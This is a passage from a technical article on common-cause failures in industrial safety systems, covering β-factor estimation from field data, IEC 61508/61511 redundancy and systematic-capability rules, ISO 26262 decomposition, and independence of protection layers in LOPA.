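Most of the shared failures of shutdown valves had little to do with wear. Nineteen valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. Eleven were of a type that opens on loss of power, but the plant needed valves that close. On one installation, all ten valves on the pipes to the seabed closed in normal operation, but oxidised gaskets and defective springs would have kept them from closing at low pressure. A second valve of the same type would not have helped in any of these cases.

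Field values of β are harder to compare with Annex D, because IEC limits the annex to hardware-related failures. A field β of 12% that includes wrongly chosen valves does not prove that a checklist β of 5% was wrong for the failures it covers. Comparing field values with the PDS handbook is fairer, because PDS values are meant to include human errors.

Individual installations also differed widely from these averages. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% to 40%. In the example, the second valve would reduce the PFD by a factor of about sixteen at 5%, but only about two and a half at 40%. On one installation, every hidden fire damper failure was shared, while others had no shared failures for some types of equipment.

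### What one event does to the estimate

Estimating β from these counts requires assumptions that can affect the result as much as the data do. Of the level transmitters' 54 hidden failures, 41 occurred alone and the other 13 occurred in three events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters.

The simplest estimate is the shared fraction, 13/54, or 24%. It is probably too high for a redundant pair, because the nine transmitters did not necessarily protect the same vessel. Counting each event as only two failures gives 6/47, or 13%, which is probably too low. Hauge and colleagues gave most weight to an estimate that follows the PDS definition of β, which concerns one particular pair of components. If Y is the number of failures in an event and n is the number of components exposed to the same cause, then:

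β = ΣY(Y − 1) / [(n − 1)ΣY]

The records did not give the group size, n, so the team set it at nine, the size of the largest event. The result is (9 × 8 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/(8 × 54), or 18%. If all the groups are the same size, n cannot be smaller than nine, so 18% is the highest estimate the formula can produce. With groups of 20, the same failures give 7%.

The event with nine failures arose from a measuring method that did not suit the liquid. If that event is excluded, all three estimates fall to 9%. The suggested value of 15% is a compromise for all process transmitters, and the 20% for fire dampers is well below the 36% to 52% that the formulas gave. The suggested values are based on real failures, but choosing them still required engineering judgement.

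Decisions about what to count can also change the result. One installation had 34 failed flame detectors of an old type, all of which it replaced. The team excluded them, though it acknowledged that they could count as a common-cause failure from poor design. Including them would have raised the shared fraction for fire detectors from 29% to 54%. The study may also have missed shared failures, because it did not count failures that had the same cause but appeared in different tests, and many notifications did not record a cause.

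### Nuclear records

The nuclear industry has collected this kind of data for longer. Hauge and colleagues describe the International Common Cause Data Exchange, which began in 1994 and pools records from nine countries. The Nuclear Energy Agency has run it since 1998. A Swedish collection from 1992 contains about 200 failure events for safety and relief valves in boiling water reactors. Before the SINTEF study, the petroleum industry took its β values mostly from expert judgement and nuclear figures.

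Values of β from nuclear plants are hard to apply elsewhere, partly because the definitions of common-cause failure differ. The Nuclear Energy Agency counts one when a shared cause leaves at least two components in a failed state at the same time. The definition in IEC 61508 also requires the system to fail. If a shared cause disables two of four sensors and the other two can still shut the plant down, nuclear analysts would count the event but a strict reader of IEC 61508 would not, so the same records could produce two values of β.

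*Facilitating β-Factor Estimation for Common Cause Failures of Safety-Related System* (Govardhan Rao, 2024) describes an attempt by Park, Park and Lee to derive scores for the IEC checklist from nuclear plant failures. This replaces judgement with data, but the data come from one industry. Even among the six Norwegian installations, the SINTEF team generally did not find the same shared failure at more than one site.

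### Adding people and organisations to the checklist

Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, object that the standard does not explain how it assigns its scores, so anyone adding a question for a new technology cannot know how many points to give it. They also find that the standard has too few questions about people. Their version adds 33 questions, for a total of 70 in ten groups, including whether installers, inspectors and testers understand common-cause failures.

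The method starts with a ceiling for β that depends on the organisation's safety culture: 10% if it is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor. Each group of defences then scores 1 point if every answer is favourable, 5 if at least half are, and 10 if fewer are. Multiplying the ceiling by the total score and dividing by 100, the maximum score, gives β. The worked example covers three pressure sensors in an organisation with a strong safety culture. One group scores 1, seven score 5 and two score 10, for a total of 56 points, so β is 56% of 10%, or 5.6%.

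The arithmetic is easier to follow than IEC's, but the 1, 5 and 10 points are as much a matter of judgement as the scores they replace. A group with 14 favourable answers out of 15 earns no more credit than a group with eight, and a question that does not apply counts as a yes. Safety culture has by far the largest effect. A poor safety culture would raise the sensors' β from 5.6% to 16.8%, while losing full marks for separation would raise it only to 6.0%. An owner who wants a low β therefore has a strong incentive to judge its own culture generously.

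Some evidence supports giving more weight to operations. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) reports that most of the common-cause failures in past railway safety events had operational causes, whereas IEC 61508 emphasises design. The Norwegian records are more mixed. Hauge and colleagues attribute 35% of the common-cause problems with shutdown valves to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 45% to design. For pressure transmitters, the figures are 40% and 25%. These percentages are approximate because Hauge and colleagues weighted the events partly by judgement.

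Govardhan Rao also argues that the IEC method often overestimates β, which leads to unnecessary cost. The offshore results suggest the opposite. His claim is about railways, where it is hard to check because there is no database of common-cause failures like the nuclear industry's.

### How many failures it takes to support a low β

A single plant can rarely estimate β reliably from its own records. An average installation in the SINTEF study had about 150 pressure transmitters, with fewer than two hidden dangerous failures found among them each year. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 5%, it would need at least 59 failures in a row with none shared, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That would take more than 30 years. The number needed is actually higher, because shared failures occur in groups and each group counts as only one piece of evidence.

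Pooling data from six installations shortens the wait, but the average doesn't describe any particular plant. Hauge and colleagues suggest starting with a β from design and adjusting it as failure data accumulate. If the design assumed 10% for shutdown valves and ten years pass without a shared failure, the owner could lower the value somewhat, but not to zero. Hauge and colleagues also wrote new checklists for valves and for fire and gas detectors, which adjust the field averages for local conditions such as sand in the flow or one crew calibrating every device.

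A checklist shows which defences exist more reliably than it estimates β. An inspector can confirm that two cables run along separate routes, but not that this should score 3 points, or that a total of 70 points means a β of 2%. For valves and transmitters, the field averages give a designer reason to start at 10% to 15%. A claim of 2% needs a specific account of which shared causes the plant has removed, because neither the checklist nor a few years without a common-cause failure can establish it.

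## Minimum redundancy rules and the limit on combining weaker elements

A PFD calculation depends on failure rates and a β that a designer can easily set too low. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 therefore also require a minimum hardware fault tolerance, however low the calculated PFD is. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of hardware faults that a subsystem, such as the group of sensors, can have and still perform its safety function. For M-out-of-N voting, it is N − M. A single sensor has a fault tolerance of 0, 1oo2 and 2oo3 arrangements both have 1, and 1oo3 has 2. A 2oo2 pair has 0 because it needs both sensors. *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2009) explains that the standards use such rules to stop designers from choosing hardware based on calculations alone.

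### Why a good PFD is not enough

*Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006) gives several reasons to distrust a calculated PFD. The failure rates are uncertain, analysts may overlook some failure modes, and the calculation usually leaves out software. The result is also an average, and just before a test a single valve is about twice as likely to be stuck as the average indicates.

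A second device protects the owner against some of these errors. The shutdown valve in the earlier example had a PFD of 0.0095, just inside the SIL 2 band. If its true failure rate is double the assumed one, its PFD is 0.019 and it reaches only SIL 1. For a 1oo2 pair of the same valves with a β of 10%, the same error raises the PFD from 0.00105 to 0.0023, and the pair stays in the SIL 2 band.

The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) describes industrial failure databases as generally conservative, because they often include failures other than random hardware failures. It also warns that reliability figures for similar components vary between data sources. A designer who picks the lowest of several published failure rates may lose the margin a conservative database would have provided.

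### The route based on safe failures

Part 2 of IEC 61508 offers two ways to find the minimum fault tolerance. Route 1H starts from the type of device and its safe failure fraction.

A device is type A, or simple, if engineers know all the ways it can fail, can fully predict how it behaves when it fails, and have enough field data to support its failure rates. If any of these conditions isn't met, the device is type B. Valves are usually type A, and devices with application software are usually type B.

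The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of a device's failures that are either harmless to the safety function or quickly revealed:

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, such as a fault that shuts the plant down for no reason, and λDD and λDU are the rates of detected and hidden dangerous failures, as before. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, list the highest SIL that a subsystem of identical devices can claim:

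| Safe failure fraction | Type A, fault tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 | Type B, fault tolerance 0 / 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 | Not allowed / SIL 1 / 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 | SIL 1 / 2 / 3 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 2 / 3 / 4 |
| 99% or above | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 | SIL 3 / 4 / 4 |

*Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014) shows an example data sheet for a type B position sensor. The sensor has 2.8 safe failures, 3.2 detected dangerous failures and 2.1 undetected ones per million hours, so its SFF is 6.0/8.1, or 74%. Its PFD of 0.0094 is in the SIL 2 band, but the table allows a single sensor of this kind only SIL 1. For SIL 2, the designer has to install two in a 1oo2 arrangement or three in 2oo3.

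If the channels differ, the designer first rates each one on its own. The designer can then claim the highest of those ratings for the subsystem, plus one level for each fault the subsystem tolerates. Under this rule, a SIL 2 channel and a SIL 1 channel in a 1oo2 arrangement reach SIL 3.

Engineers dispute whether the SFF is a good basis for minimum redundancy rules. Because it is a ratio, a manufacturer can raise it by adding harmless failures. If the maker of Reeve's sensor added features that failed safely 12.9 times per million hours, the SFF would rise from 74% to 90%, and one sensor would be enough for SIL 2, even though hidden dangerous failures would be as frequent as before. Lundteigen and Rausand pointed out this loophole in 2006, when the standards did not restrict what counted as a safe failure. According to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*, the current edition makes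 clear that only failures that force a safe state count. Indicator lamp failures therefore no longer raise the SFF, but failures that cause false shutdowns still do.

Lundteigen and Rausand suggested replacing the SFF with a diagnostic failure fraction, which is the rate of dangerous detected failures (λDD) divided by the total failure rate. For the sensor, this fraction falls from 39% to 15% when the maker adds the harmless failures. IEC would have to recalibrate its tables to use it.

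Counting detected failures as safe in the SFF is also questionable, because it assumes that somebody repairs them promptly. The Norwegian plant records showed that this doesn't always happen. The standards also don't make clear which tests count as self-tests. A partial-stroke test, for example, moves a valve a short way to check that it isn't stuck. If this counts as a self-test, some hidden failures become detected ones and the SFF rises. Lundteigen and Rausand ask whether it should matter if the test runs every week or every two months.

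They also question how IEC arrived at the table and whether such prescriptive rules can give false comfort, but they consider minimum redundancy a useful way to preserve good practice.

### The route based on field data

Route 2H, which IEC added in 2010, does not use the safe failure fraction (SFF). Its minimum redundancy table depends only on the required SIL and how often the safety function has to act. NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements* defines low demand as no more than once a year.

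| Required SIL | Mode of operation | Minimum fault tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 0 |
| 2 | Low demand | 0 |
| 2 | High demand or continuous | 1 |
| 3 | Any | 1 |
| 4 | Any | 2 |

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 uses the same table. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means*, approves of the change because plant owners, the main users of that standard, have access to field data. Clause 11.4.3 also still allows them to use Route 1H, as shown in a selection chart from the instrument maker PR electronics.

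Route 2H allows lower redundancy but requires better evidence. According to the refining magazine PTQ (2024), the designer must account for uncertainty in the failure data and improve the system until there is more than 90% confidence that it meets its target.

This condition can substantially raise the calculated PFD when data are scarce. Suppose the shutdown valve's rate of 2.1 hidden failures per million hours comes from three failures in 1.43 million hours, or about 163 valve-years. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the 90% upper limit is 4.7 per million hours. At that rate, the chance of seeing three or fewer failures in those hours would be only 10%. The valve's PFD is then 0.021 instead of 0.0095, and it no longer reaches SIL 2. With 30 failures in ten times as many hours, the limit drops to 2.7 per million hours and the PFD to 0.012. Testing the valve twice a year would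 then lower the PFD to about 0.006.

Generowicz (2016) reported in *Functional Safety: the next edition of IEC 61511* that the new edition, then about to be published, would require an equivalent demonstration of confidence but would not specify 90%.

Manufacturers can draw on much larger records. A certification report for Emerson's Rosemount 2051 pressure transmitter uses failure rates based on more than 400 billion operating hours in the process industry. On this evidence, the transmitter, a type B device, qualifies for SIL 2 alone or SIL 3 with a fault tolerance of 1. Under Route 1H, it would need an SFF of at least 90% for the same ratings. But a large record does not apply to every site. PTQ warns designers not to compare an instrument used under the sea with one in clean water.

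Past use is also weak evidence about systematic faults. A transmitter whose software has frozen may recover when a technician breaks the circuit to insert a meter, because the interruption restarts it. The technician then finds nothing wrong and records a loose connection. If the manufacturer has changed the software since the record began, the record describes a different product. Derbyshire notes that the 2016 edition requires owners who rely on past use to identify each device by its revision number and justify the evidence again after any change. He has seen reliability claims that gave no source for their data.

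### A SIL 2 function and a SIL 3 function

Suppose the vessel's SIS uses a pressure sensor with the same failure rates as Reeve's position sensor, a type B logic solver with an SFF of 95%, and a type A valve with an SFF below 60%. Demands come less than once a year, and one working device of each kind is enough. Designers apply the tables to each subsystem separately and can claim only the lowest result for the whole function. The table gives the number of devices required.

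| Subsystem | SIL 2, Route 1H | SIL 2, Route 2H | SIL 3, Route 1H | SIL 3, Route 2H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Logic solvers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Valves | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |

Most of the practical trouble with the redundancy rules involved valves. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 required three valves in series for a SIL 3 function unless they had continuous automatic diagnostics, which process plants can seldom arrange. Generowicz reports that most plants installed two anyway, because a third valve costs more and increases the risk of a false shutdown. The 2016 edition allows two valves for a SIL 3 function.

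These numbers are minimums, and the calculated PFD may require more. One sensor and one valve satisfy Route 2H for SIL 2 if the data are good enough, but their PFDs of 0.0094 and 0.0095 add up to 0.019, which is only SIL 1. Two valves satisfy it for SIL 3, but with a β of 10% their PFD of 0.00105 just misses the SIL 3 band, even before the sensors and logic solvers are included.

### Two controllers with the same fault

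Duplicating a device is enough to meet the minimum, because the rule covers only hardware faults. Two identical controllers in a 1oo2 arrangement have the hardware fault tolerance of 1 that SIL 3 requires, even if they run the same faulty program and both fail to respond to a dangerous rise in pressure.

IEC 61508 therefore rates each element separately for systematic faults. An element's systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, expresses the level of confidence that its protection against such faults is good enough for the SIL of the same number, provided the user follows its safety manual. Reeve lists three ways to demonstrate it: following the standard's development process (Route 1S), arguing from a record of past use (Route 2S), or, for software that already exists, meeting separate requirements in Part 3 of the standard (Route 3S). The development process becomes stricter at higher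 levels. At SIL 4, for example, project management for the final validation must be highly effective, which includes keeping validation independent of design.

Systematic capability is a judgement about how well people did their work, so adding a second identical device does not improve it. For example, two identical pressure transmitters, each suitable for SIL 2 and rated SC 2, may meet both the PFD and the fault tolerance requirements for SIL 3 in a 1oo2 arrangement. But they are likely to have the same systematic faults, so the pair is still SC 2 and can serve only a SIL 2 function.

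### One level higher, and no further

Under clause 7.4.3.2 of IEC 61508-2, two elements rated SC N can together count as SC N + 1 if they are sufficiently independent and a systematic fault in one cannot defeat the safety function without a second systematic fault in the other. Clause 7.4.3.3 limits the gain to one level regardless of the number of elements, so three independent SC 2 elements together still count only as SC 3.

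When the ratings differ, Reeve adds the extra level to the lowest rating. An SC 1 element and an SC 2 element together reach SC 2, no better than the SC 2 element alone. This is stricter than the hardware rule, which starts from the highest rating and adds a level for each tolerated fault. In one of Reeve's examples, three redundant elements are suitable for SIL 2, SIL 1 and SIL 2 and have ratings of SC 2, SC 2 and SC 3. The hardware rule allows SIL 4 (2 + 2), but the systematic rule limits the subsystem to SIL 3 (2 + 1).

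Treating these ratings as probabilities, which IEC does not do, gives a rough idea of how cautious the limit is. Suppose systematic faults made an SC 2 element fail on at most one demand in 100, and an SC 3 element on at most one in 1,000. When two SC 2 elements are combined, the rule would then credit the second with stopping nine in ten of the demands on which the first fails, whereas full independence would allow 99 in 100. For two SC 3 elements, the credit would still be nine in ten, compared with 999 in 1,000 under full independence. The limit therefore allows for the kind of 10% overlap in the example of the SIS and the relief valve.

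Clause 7.4.3.4 requires designers to justify sufficient independence with a common-cause failure analysis, whose rigour depends on the SIL. *Systematic Safety Integrity*, by the process safety consultancy Kenexis, quotes the standard's suggested approaches. Designers can use different methods or types of equipment, and avoid shared procedures for operation, maintenance or testing. They can also avoid a shared power supply or other service whose failure would disable all the elements. Two SC 2 transmitters from different manufacturers could qualify as SC 3 if they measure at different points and have different maintenance requirements. Different manufacturers alone may not be enough, because sensors using the same technology react similarly to outside disturbances, according to PTQ.

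In *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ricque (2013) objects that the rule can count the same redundancy twice. A SIL 3 function already needs two devices to tolerate a hardware fault. If the second device also raises the pair from SC 2 to SC 3, a designer has no reason to pay for SC 3 devices. Ricque suggests requiring one more level of fault tolerance in such cases, or making diversity mandatory. The independence condition partly addresses the objection, because a second copy of the same device gets no credit for systematic faults, but the rule can still count the redundancy twice when the devices differ.

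Kenexis disagrees with vendors who say systematic failures are unlikely when the devices are diverse. It stresses that a systematic capability (SC) rating covers only the manufacturer's work, and that the engineers who connect and configure the devices can still introduce faults. According to Kenexis, systematic capability appears only as a definition in the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, so the standard does not require process plants to add up SC numbers, though they must still take steps against systematic faults.

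### Splitting an automotive integrity level

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has a related rule called decomposition. The standard grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D (strictest), and uses the label QM for requirements that need only ordinary quality management. Microchip's *System Design Approach* quotes the definition of decomposition, in which a designer assigns redundant safety requirements to elements "with sufficient independence" that serve the same safety goal, and each requirement can then have a lower ASIL.

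| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C + A, B + B or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels in each split add up to the original level. Two ASIL B elements can therefore meet an ASIL D requirement, which is a gain of two levels, while two SC 2 elements under IEC 61508 gain only one. The automotive rule relies more on the claim of independence, but this does not prove that it is laxer, because the two scales do not match level for level.

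For that reason, ISO 26262 requires a dependent failure analysis, in which the designer looks for common causes and cascading failures that could defeat both elements. Suppose a car has an ASIL D requirement never to brake hard without a command. The designer gives the brake controller an ASIL B requirement and adds an ASIL B monitor that can cut off the brake pressure. If both rely on the same speed sensor, one false reading could make the controller brake and the monitor allow it. The designer must then give the monitor another source of information or develop the shared sensor to ASIL D. Running the same program on two chips also does not justify splitting the requirement.

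Microchip's *Rationale* explains the benefit of decomposition by multiplying the failure probabilities of the channels, provided they are independent. ISO 26262 does not let designers use decomposition to relax the targets for random hardware failures. In the braking example, the controller and monitor together must still meet the hardware targets for ASIL D, and only the rigour of their development drops to ASIL B.

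## When a safeguard counts as an independent protection layer

The redundancy rules apply to elements that serve the same safety function. A plant also has safeguards that work separately, such as an alarm, a relief valve and a safety instrumented system (SIS). Analysts commonly credit these together using layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the PFD of each independent protection layer. To count as an independent protection layer, a safeguard must be able to prevent the harm regardless of what started the event or what the other safeguards do.

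Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom helped originate LOPA, review its use in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. They think analysts have probably carried out several million LOPAs, most of them since the first textbook appeared in 2001. They expect a result to be right only to within a factor of ten, and only if the analyst has followed the rules on independence.

### A compressor scenario in numbers

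*Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) works through a LOPA for a gas compressor. Too much pressure in the piping could release gas into the compressor building, and an explosion there could kill two people. The study team set a target of at most one such explosion in ten million years, or 10⁻⁷ a year. It considered three ways the pressure could rise.

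| | Surge from the gas supply | Valve closes downstream | Control system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the gas ignites | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PFD of the control system | 0.1 | 0.1 | No credit |
| Probability that someone is in the building | 1/72 | 1/72 | 1/72 |
| Fatal explosions per year without an SIS | 0.0000014 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
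| PFD required of the SIS | 0.07 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

The valve closes between once a year and once in ten years, and the table uses the higher frequency. Each required PFD is the target divided by the frequency above it. The published table gives 0.7 for the surge, apparently a misprint. The alarm gets no credit in any column because an operator would not have time to act on it.

If a closed valve starts the event, the control system can still reduce the pressure, so the team credits the control system with stopping nine events in ten. If the control system itself starts the event, the team cannot credit it as protection. An analyst who did so would calculate a required PFD of 0.007 and specify a SIL 2 function where the plant needs SIL 3.

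One SIS has to deal with all three causes, and the method Foord and colleagues describe adds the three frequencies and compares the sum with the target. The sum is 0.00028 a year, which lowers the required PFD to 0.00036, still in the SIL 3 band.

The factor of 1/72 comes from staff spending up to 20 minutes a day in the building, and it assumes they are no more likely to be there when the pressure is rising. Bridges and colleagues report that such estimates have usually proved wrong in real disasters, because people go to where the trouble is. In one incident at a shift change, operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from two shifts had gathered to find a fault. If somebody were always in the compressor building when the control system failed, the SIS would need a PFD of 0.00001, at the strictest end of SIL 4.

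Weather can make the multiplication wrong in the same way. Suppose the electric heating on a water pipe in Houston loses power once a year, and temperatures there are freezing 2% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a frozen pipe once in 50 years. But freezing weather causes some power failures, and if it caused all of them, the pipe would freeze once a year.

### The tests for credit

Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* requires, at a minimum, that a safeguard be effective, independent and auditable. A safeguard is effective if it prevents the harm when it works as designed. The compressor's alarm could not do this in the time available.

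A safeguard must be independent of the initiating event, of the failure of any part of a layer that already has credit, and of the conditions that made another layer fail. An alarm that relies on an operator gets no credit when that operator's mistake starts the event, and a cooling system that needs electricity gets none when the event is a power cut. Either may qualify in a scenario with a different cause. If two safeguards depend on each other, the analyst credits only one, and the cautious choice is the one with the higher PFD.

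A safeguard is auditable if the owner can check that it works and achieves the PFD claimed for it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, which published the LOPA textbook, uses a longer list of seven attributes, including access security and formal control of changes.

Relief valves show why auditing matters. Many have isolation valves in the pipes on either side, and if a crew leaves one closed, the relief valve cannot protect anything. Bridges and colleagues report studies by several companies that put the PFD of the relief valve itself at 0.001 to 0.02, and the probability of finding an isolation valve closed, despite a tag stating that it was sealed open, at 0.01 to 0.04. The committee for a later textbook therefore set the PFD of a relief valve with isolation valves at 0.1 until the site proves by independent audit that its error rate is below 0.005, or installs something more reliable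 than tags. For the vessel described earlier, that would cut the combined factor of the SIS and the relief valve from 10,000 to 1,000.

Analysts also claim too much risk reduction when they count one system several times. Kenexis describes a team that listed four shutdowns of a compressor, triggered by high level, vibration, motor current and pressure. The plant had a logic solver rated for SIL 3, so the team credited each shutdown with a risk reduction factor of 1,000, for a total of 10¹². The four shutdowns had separate sensors, but all stopped the machine through the same final element, and at least three shared the logic solver. Their combined PFD could not be lower than that of the shared equipment.

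Bridges and colleagues have seen organisations split a single safety function on paper for the same reason. For example, an SIS might have two sensors in a 1oo2 arrangement, two valves in another, and one logic solver. The PFD is 0.003 for each sensor, 0.0065 for each valve and 0.0005 for the solver. If the SIS is treated as two separate functions, each with one sensor, one solver and one valve, each function has a PFD of 0.01, and the product is 0.0001. But the shared solver alone has a PFD five times that. With a β of 10% for the sensors and valves, the actual PFD of the SIS is about 0.0015.

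### Limits on the control system

The basic process control system causes the most difficulty because a plant may use it for control, alarms and automatic corrections at the same time. Clause 9 of IEC 61511 limits how much credit the system can receive as a protection layer. In a Kenexis podcast, Ed Marszal, a member of the standards committee, reads out and explains the 2016 edition of the clause.

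An analyst can credit a protection layer in the control system with a risk reduction factor of at most 10, unless the owner builds the system to the standard's requirements for safety systems. The 2003 edition, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, required a factor "below 10" and did not limit how many functions an analyst could credit. It also barred analysts from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years). That rate is close to the 0.1 a year in the compressor example.

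The 2016 edition adds a limit of two control system items per scenario. The analyst may credit two protection layers in the control system, or one if a failure of that system starts the event. Marszal explains that strict independence would allow only one item, which the committee considered too restrictive.

Each credited layer must also be separate enough from the initiating source and from the other layer that anything they share does not compromise the claimed risk reduction. A note lists what to examine: processors, input and output modules, relays, field devices, networks, programs and their databases, engineering tools, operator screens and bypass tools.

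Sharing a sensor between control and protection is especially risky. Suppose the vessel's controls fail once in ten years and its SIS has a PFD of 0.01, so dangerous pressure gets past both once in 1,000 years. If both instead rely on one sensor that reads low once in 100 years, that fault starts the event and also disables the SIS, so it alone lets dangerous pressure through ten times as often. The 2003 text forbids such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

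### Three functions in a fired heater's controller

Marszal illustrates the limit with a fired heater, which heats liquid flowing through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst. In an oil refinery, the tubes may contain hydrogen, hydrocarbons and toxic hydrogen sulphide at more than 1,000 pounds per square inch, so a burst could kill people.

The SIS responds to low flow by cutting off the fuel. Restarting the heater takes a long time because the crew has to purge the firebox and relight the burners, and the interruption may spoil the product. Some owners therefore delay the SIS and let the control system act first. When flow is low, the controller reduces the fuel to a minimum flame that will not damage the tubes. The same controller raises an alarm when the tubes get too hot, so an operator can step in.

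Suppose the loop that regulates the flow fails. The initiating failure, the alarm and the automatic cutback all involve the same controller, so the analyst may credit the alarm or the cutback, but not both. The cutback probably does not qualify, because it uses the failed loop's flow sensor. If that sensor is stuck at a normal reading, the controller will not reduce the flame. The alarm measures temperature, so it can still work.

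If a pump stops instead, and operators start and stop it with a switch in the field, the controller did not cause the event, so the analyst may credit both functions. If each cause occurs once in ten years, loop failures place a demand on the SIS once in 100 years and pump failures do so once in 1,000 years. Crediting both functions after a loop failure would make the estimated demand rate ten times lower than the standard allows, and the owner might buy an SIS one integrity level too low.

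### What a shared processor does to the product

The two-item limit agrees with fault tree analysis, according to Marszal. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works back to the combinations of failures that produce it. The alarm and the cutback both fail if the shared processor fails, or if the remaining parts of both fail together. With c as the PFD of the processor, and a and b as the PFDs of everything else in the two layers, the probability of losing both is:

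P = c + (1 − c) × a × b

Marszal gives the result without figures, so these are illustrative. Let c be 0.001, and let a and b be 0.09 each, including the operator's part in the alarm. Each layer then has a PFD of 0.091 and qualifies for its factor of 10. Together they have a PFD of 0.0091, a factor of 110.

| Layers credited | Factor with separate processors | Factor with one shared processor |
|---|---|---|
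| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 580 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 940 |

Sharing the processor hardly weakens the protection from two layers, because their sensors, valves and people fail much more often than the processor does. But however many layers share it, the risk reduction factor stays below 1,000, because the processor alone fails once in 1,000 demands. Even with better field equipment, so that the unshared parts of each layer failed only once in 100 demands, the factor for two layers would be 910.

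The same arithmetic supports the stricter limit when the control system starts the event. Suppose the processor causes one in 100 loop failures. After a loop failure, one further layer fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09, or 0.099, which is just low enough for a factor of 10. Two further layers fail together with probability 0.018, so their combined factor is 55, about half of what the analyst would claim.

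A spare processor on hot standby does not remove the dependence. According to a note in clause 9, a hot backup controller is not independent of the primary one because the two share components such as the backplane (the board that the cards plug into), the firmware and the switchover mechanism. The backup takes over only when the diagnostics detect a fault in the primary. If they miss a fault, the faulty processor stays in control. In a voting safety controller, by contrast, all the processors run continuously and compare results. Marszal therefore advises engineers to regard hot standby as a way to keep the plant running, whatever the vendor calls it.

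### The dispute over crediting two functions

Engineers still disagree about whether one control system should ever count as two protection layers. Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* describes two approaches. The conservative approach assumes that the failure of one control loop disables every other loop on the same logic solver. The permissive approach assumes that the fault is probably in a sensor or a valve, so other loops can still be credited if there is evidence that the logic solver is reliable.

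The conference paper *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* supports the permissive assumption. It cites industry experience that logic solvers fail at least 100 times less often than sensors and final elements, so the logic solver still works after 99 of 100 loop failures.

Bridges and colleagues are stricter than Marszal. They would credit two control loops only if each has its own sensor, input card, processor card, output card and final element, so that the loops share only the backplane. Marszal accepts a shared processor as well. Both accept some shared hardware but differ over how reliable it has to be.

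In the fault tree above, two layers reach a factor of 100 only if the shared part has a PFD below about 0.0019. At 0.005, the factor drops to 77. The processor's hardware may well be reliable enough, but the shared part also includes the software and anything that can change it. An engineer who loads a faulty configuration, or an attacker, may disable both the alarm and the cutback. Separate processor cards would not prevent this if the same workstation programs both. Showing with 95% confidence that the combined PFD from all such causes is below 0.0019 would take almost 1,600 demands without a shared failure, far more than one heater will ever provide.

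The permissive approach is therefore well supported for random hardware faults but poorly supported for programming errors. The conservative approach is safer, but the owner of the fired heater would lose a factor of 10 in risk reduction in the pump-failure scenario and have to make it up with a better SIS or another layer.

### Comparing layers for shared causes

The limit on the control system does not settle whether other layers are independent. Clause 9.4 requires an assessment of common-cause and dependent failures among all the protection layers, and between them and the control system. Their likelihood must be "sufficiently low" compared with the overall integrity the layers have to provide. The assessment has to consider four matters, which are the same in both editions:

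- independence between the layers
- diversity between them
- physical separation
- common causes of failure, including those that layers share with the control system

Physically separate devices can still fail from the same cause. Marszal describes two flow transmitters, one for control and one for an alarm, each connected to the pipe at its own point. The same fluid can plug both connections at the same time. Analysts often assess independence after the LOPA, when a smaller group of control specialists reviews every credited safeguard in each scenario that relies on it.

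The standard does not put a number on "sufficiently low", but the designer can calculate one from the LOPA. The compressor requires a PFD of 0.0007 when the control system fails, and the note in the 2003 text that lets a SIL 2 and a SIL 1 system together meet a SIL 3 need could apply to it. The minimum risk reduction factors for the two levels multiply to 1,000, which is less than the 1,400 required, so the designer has to check the actual PFDs. Systems with PFDs of 0.005 and 0.1 would give 0.0005 if they were independent. But if the weaker system fails in 20% of the cases where the stronger one fails, instead of 10%, the combined PFD is 0.001 and the pair misses the target. The designer would have to show that this percentage is below 14%.

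### Operators, maintenance crews and bypass switches

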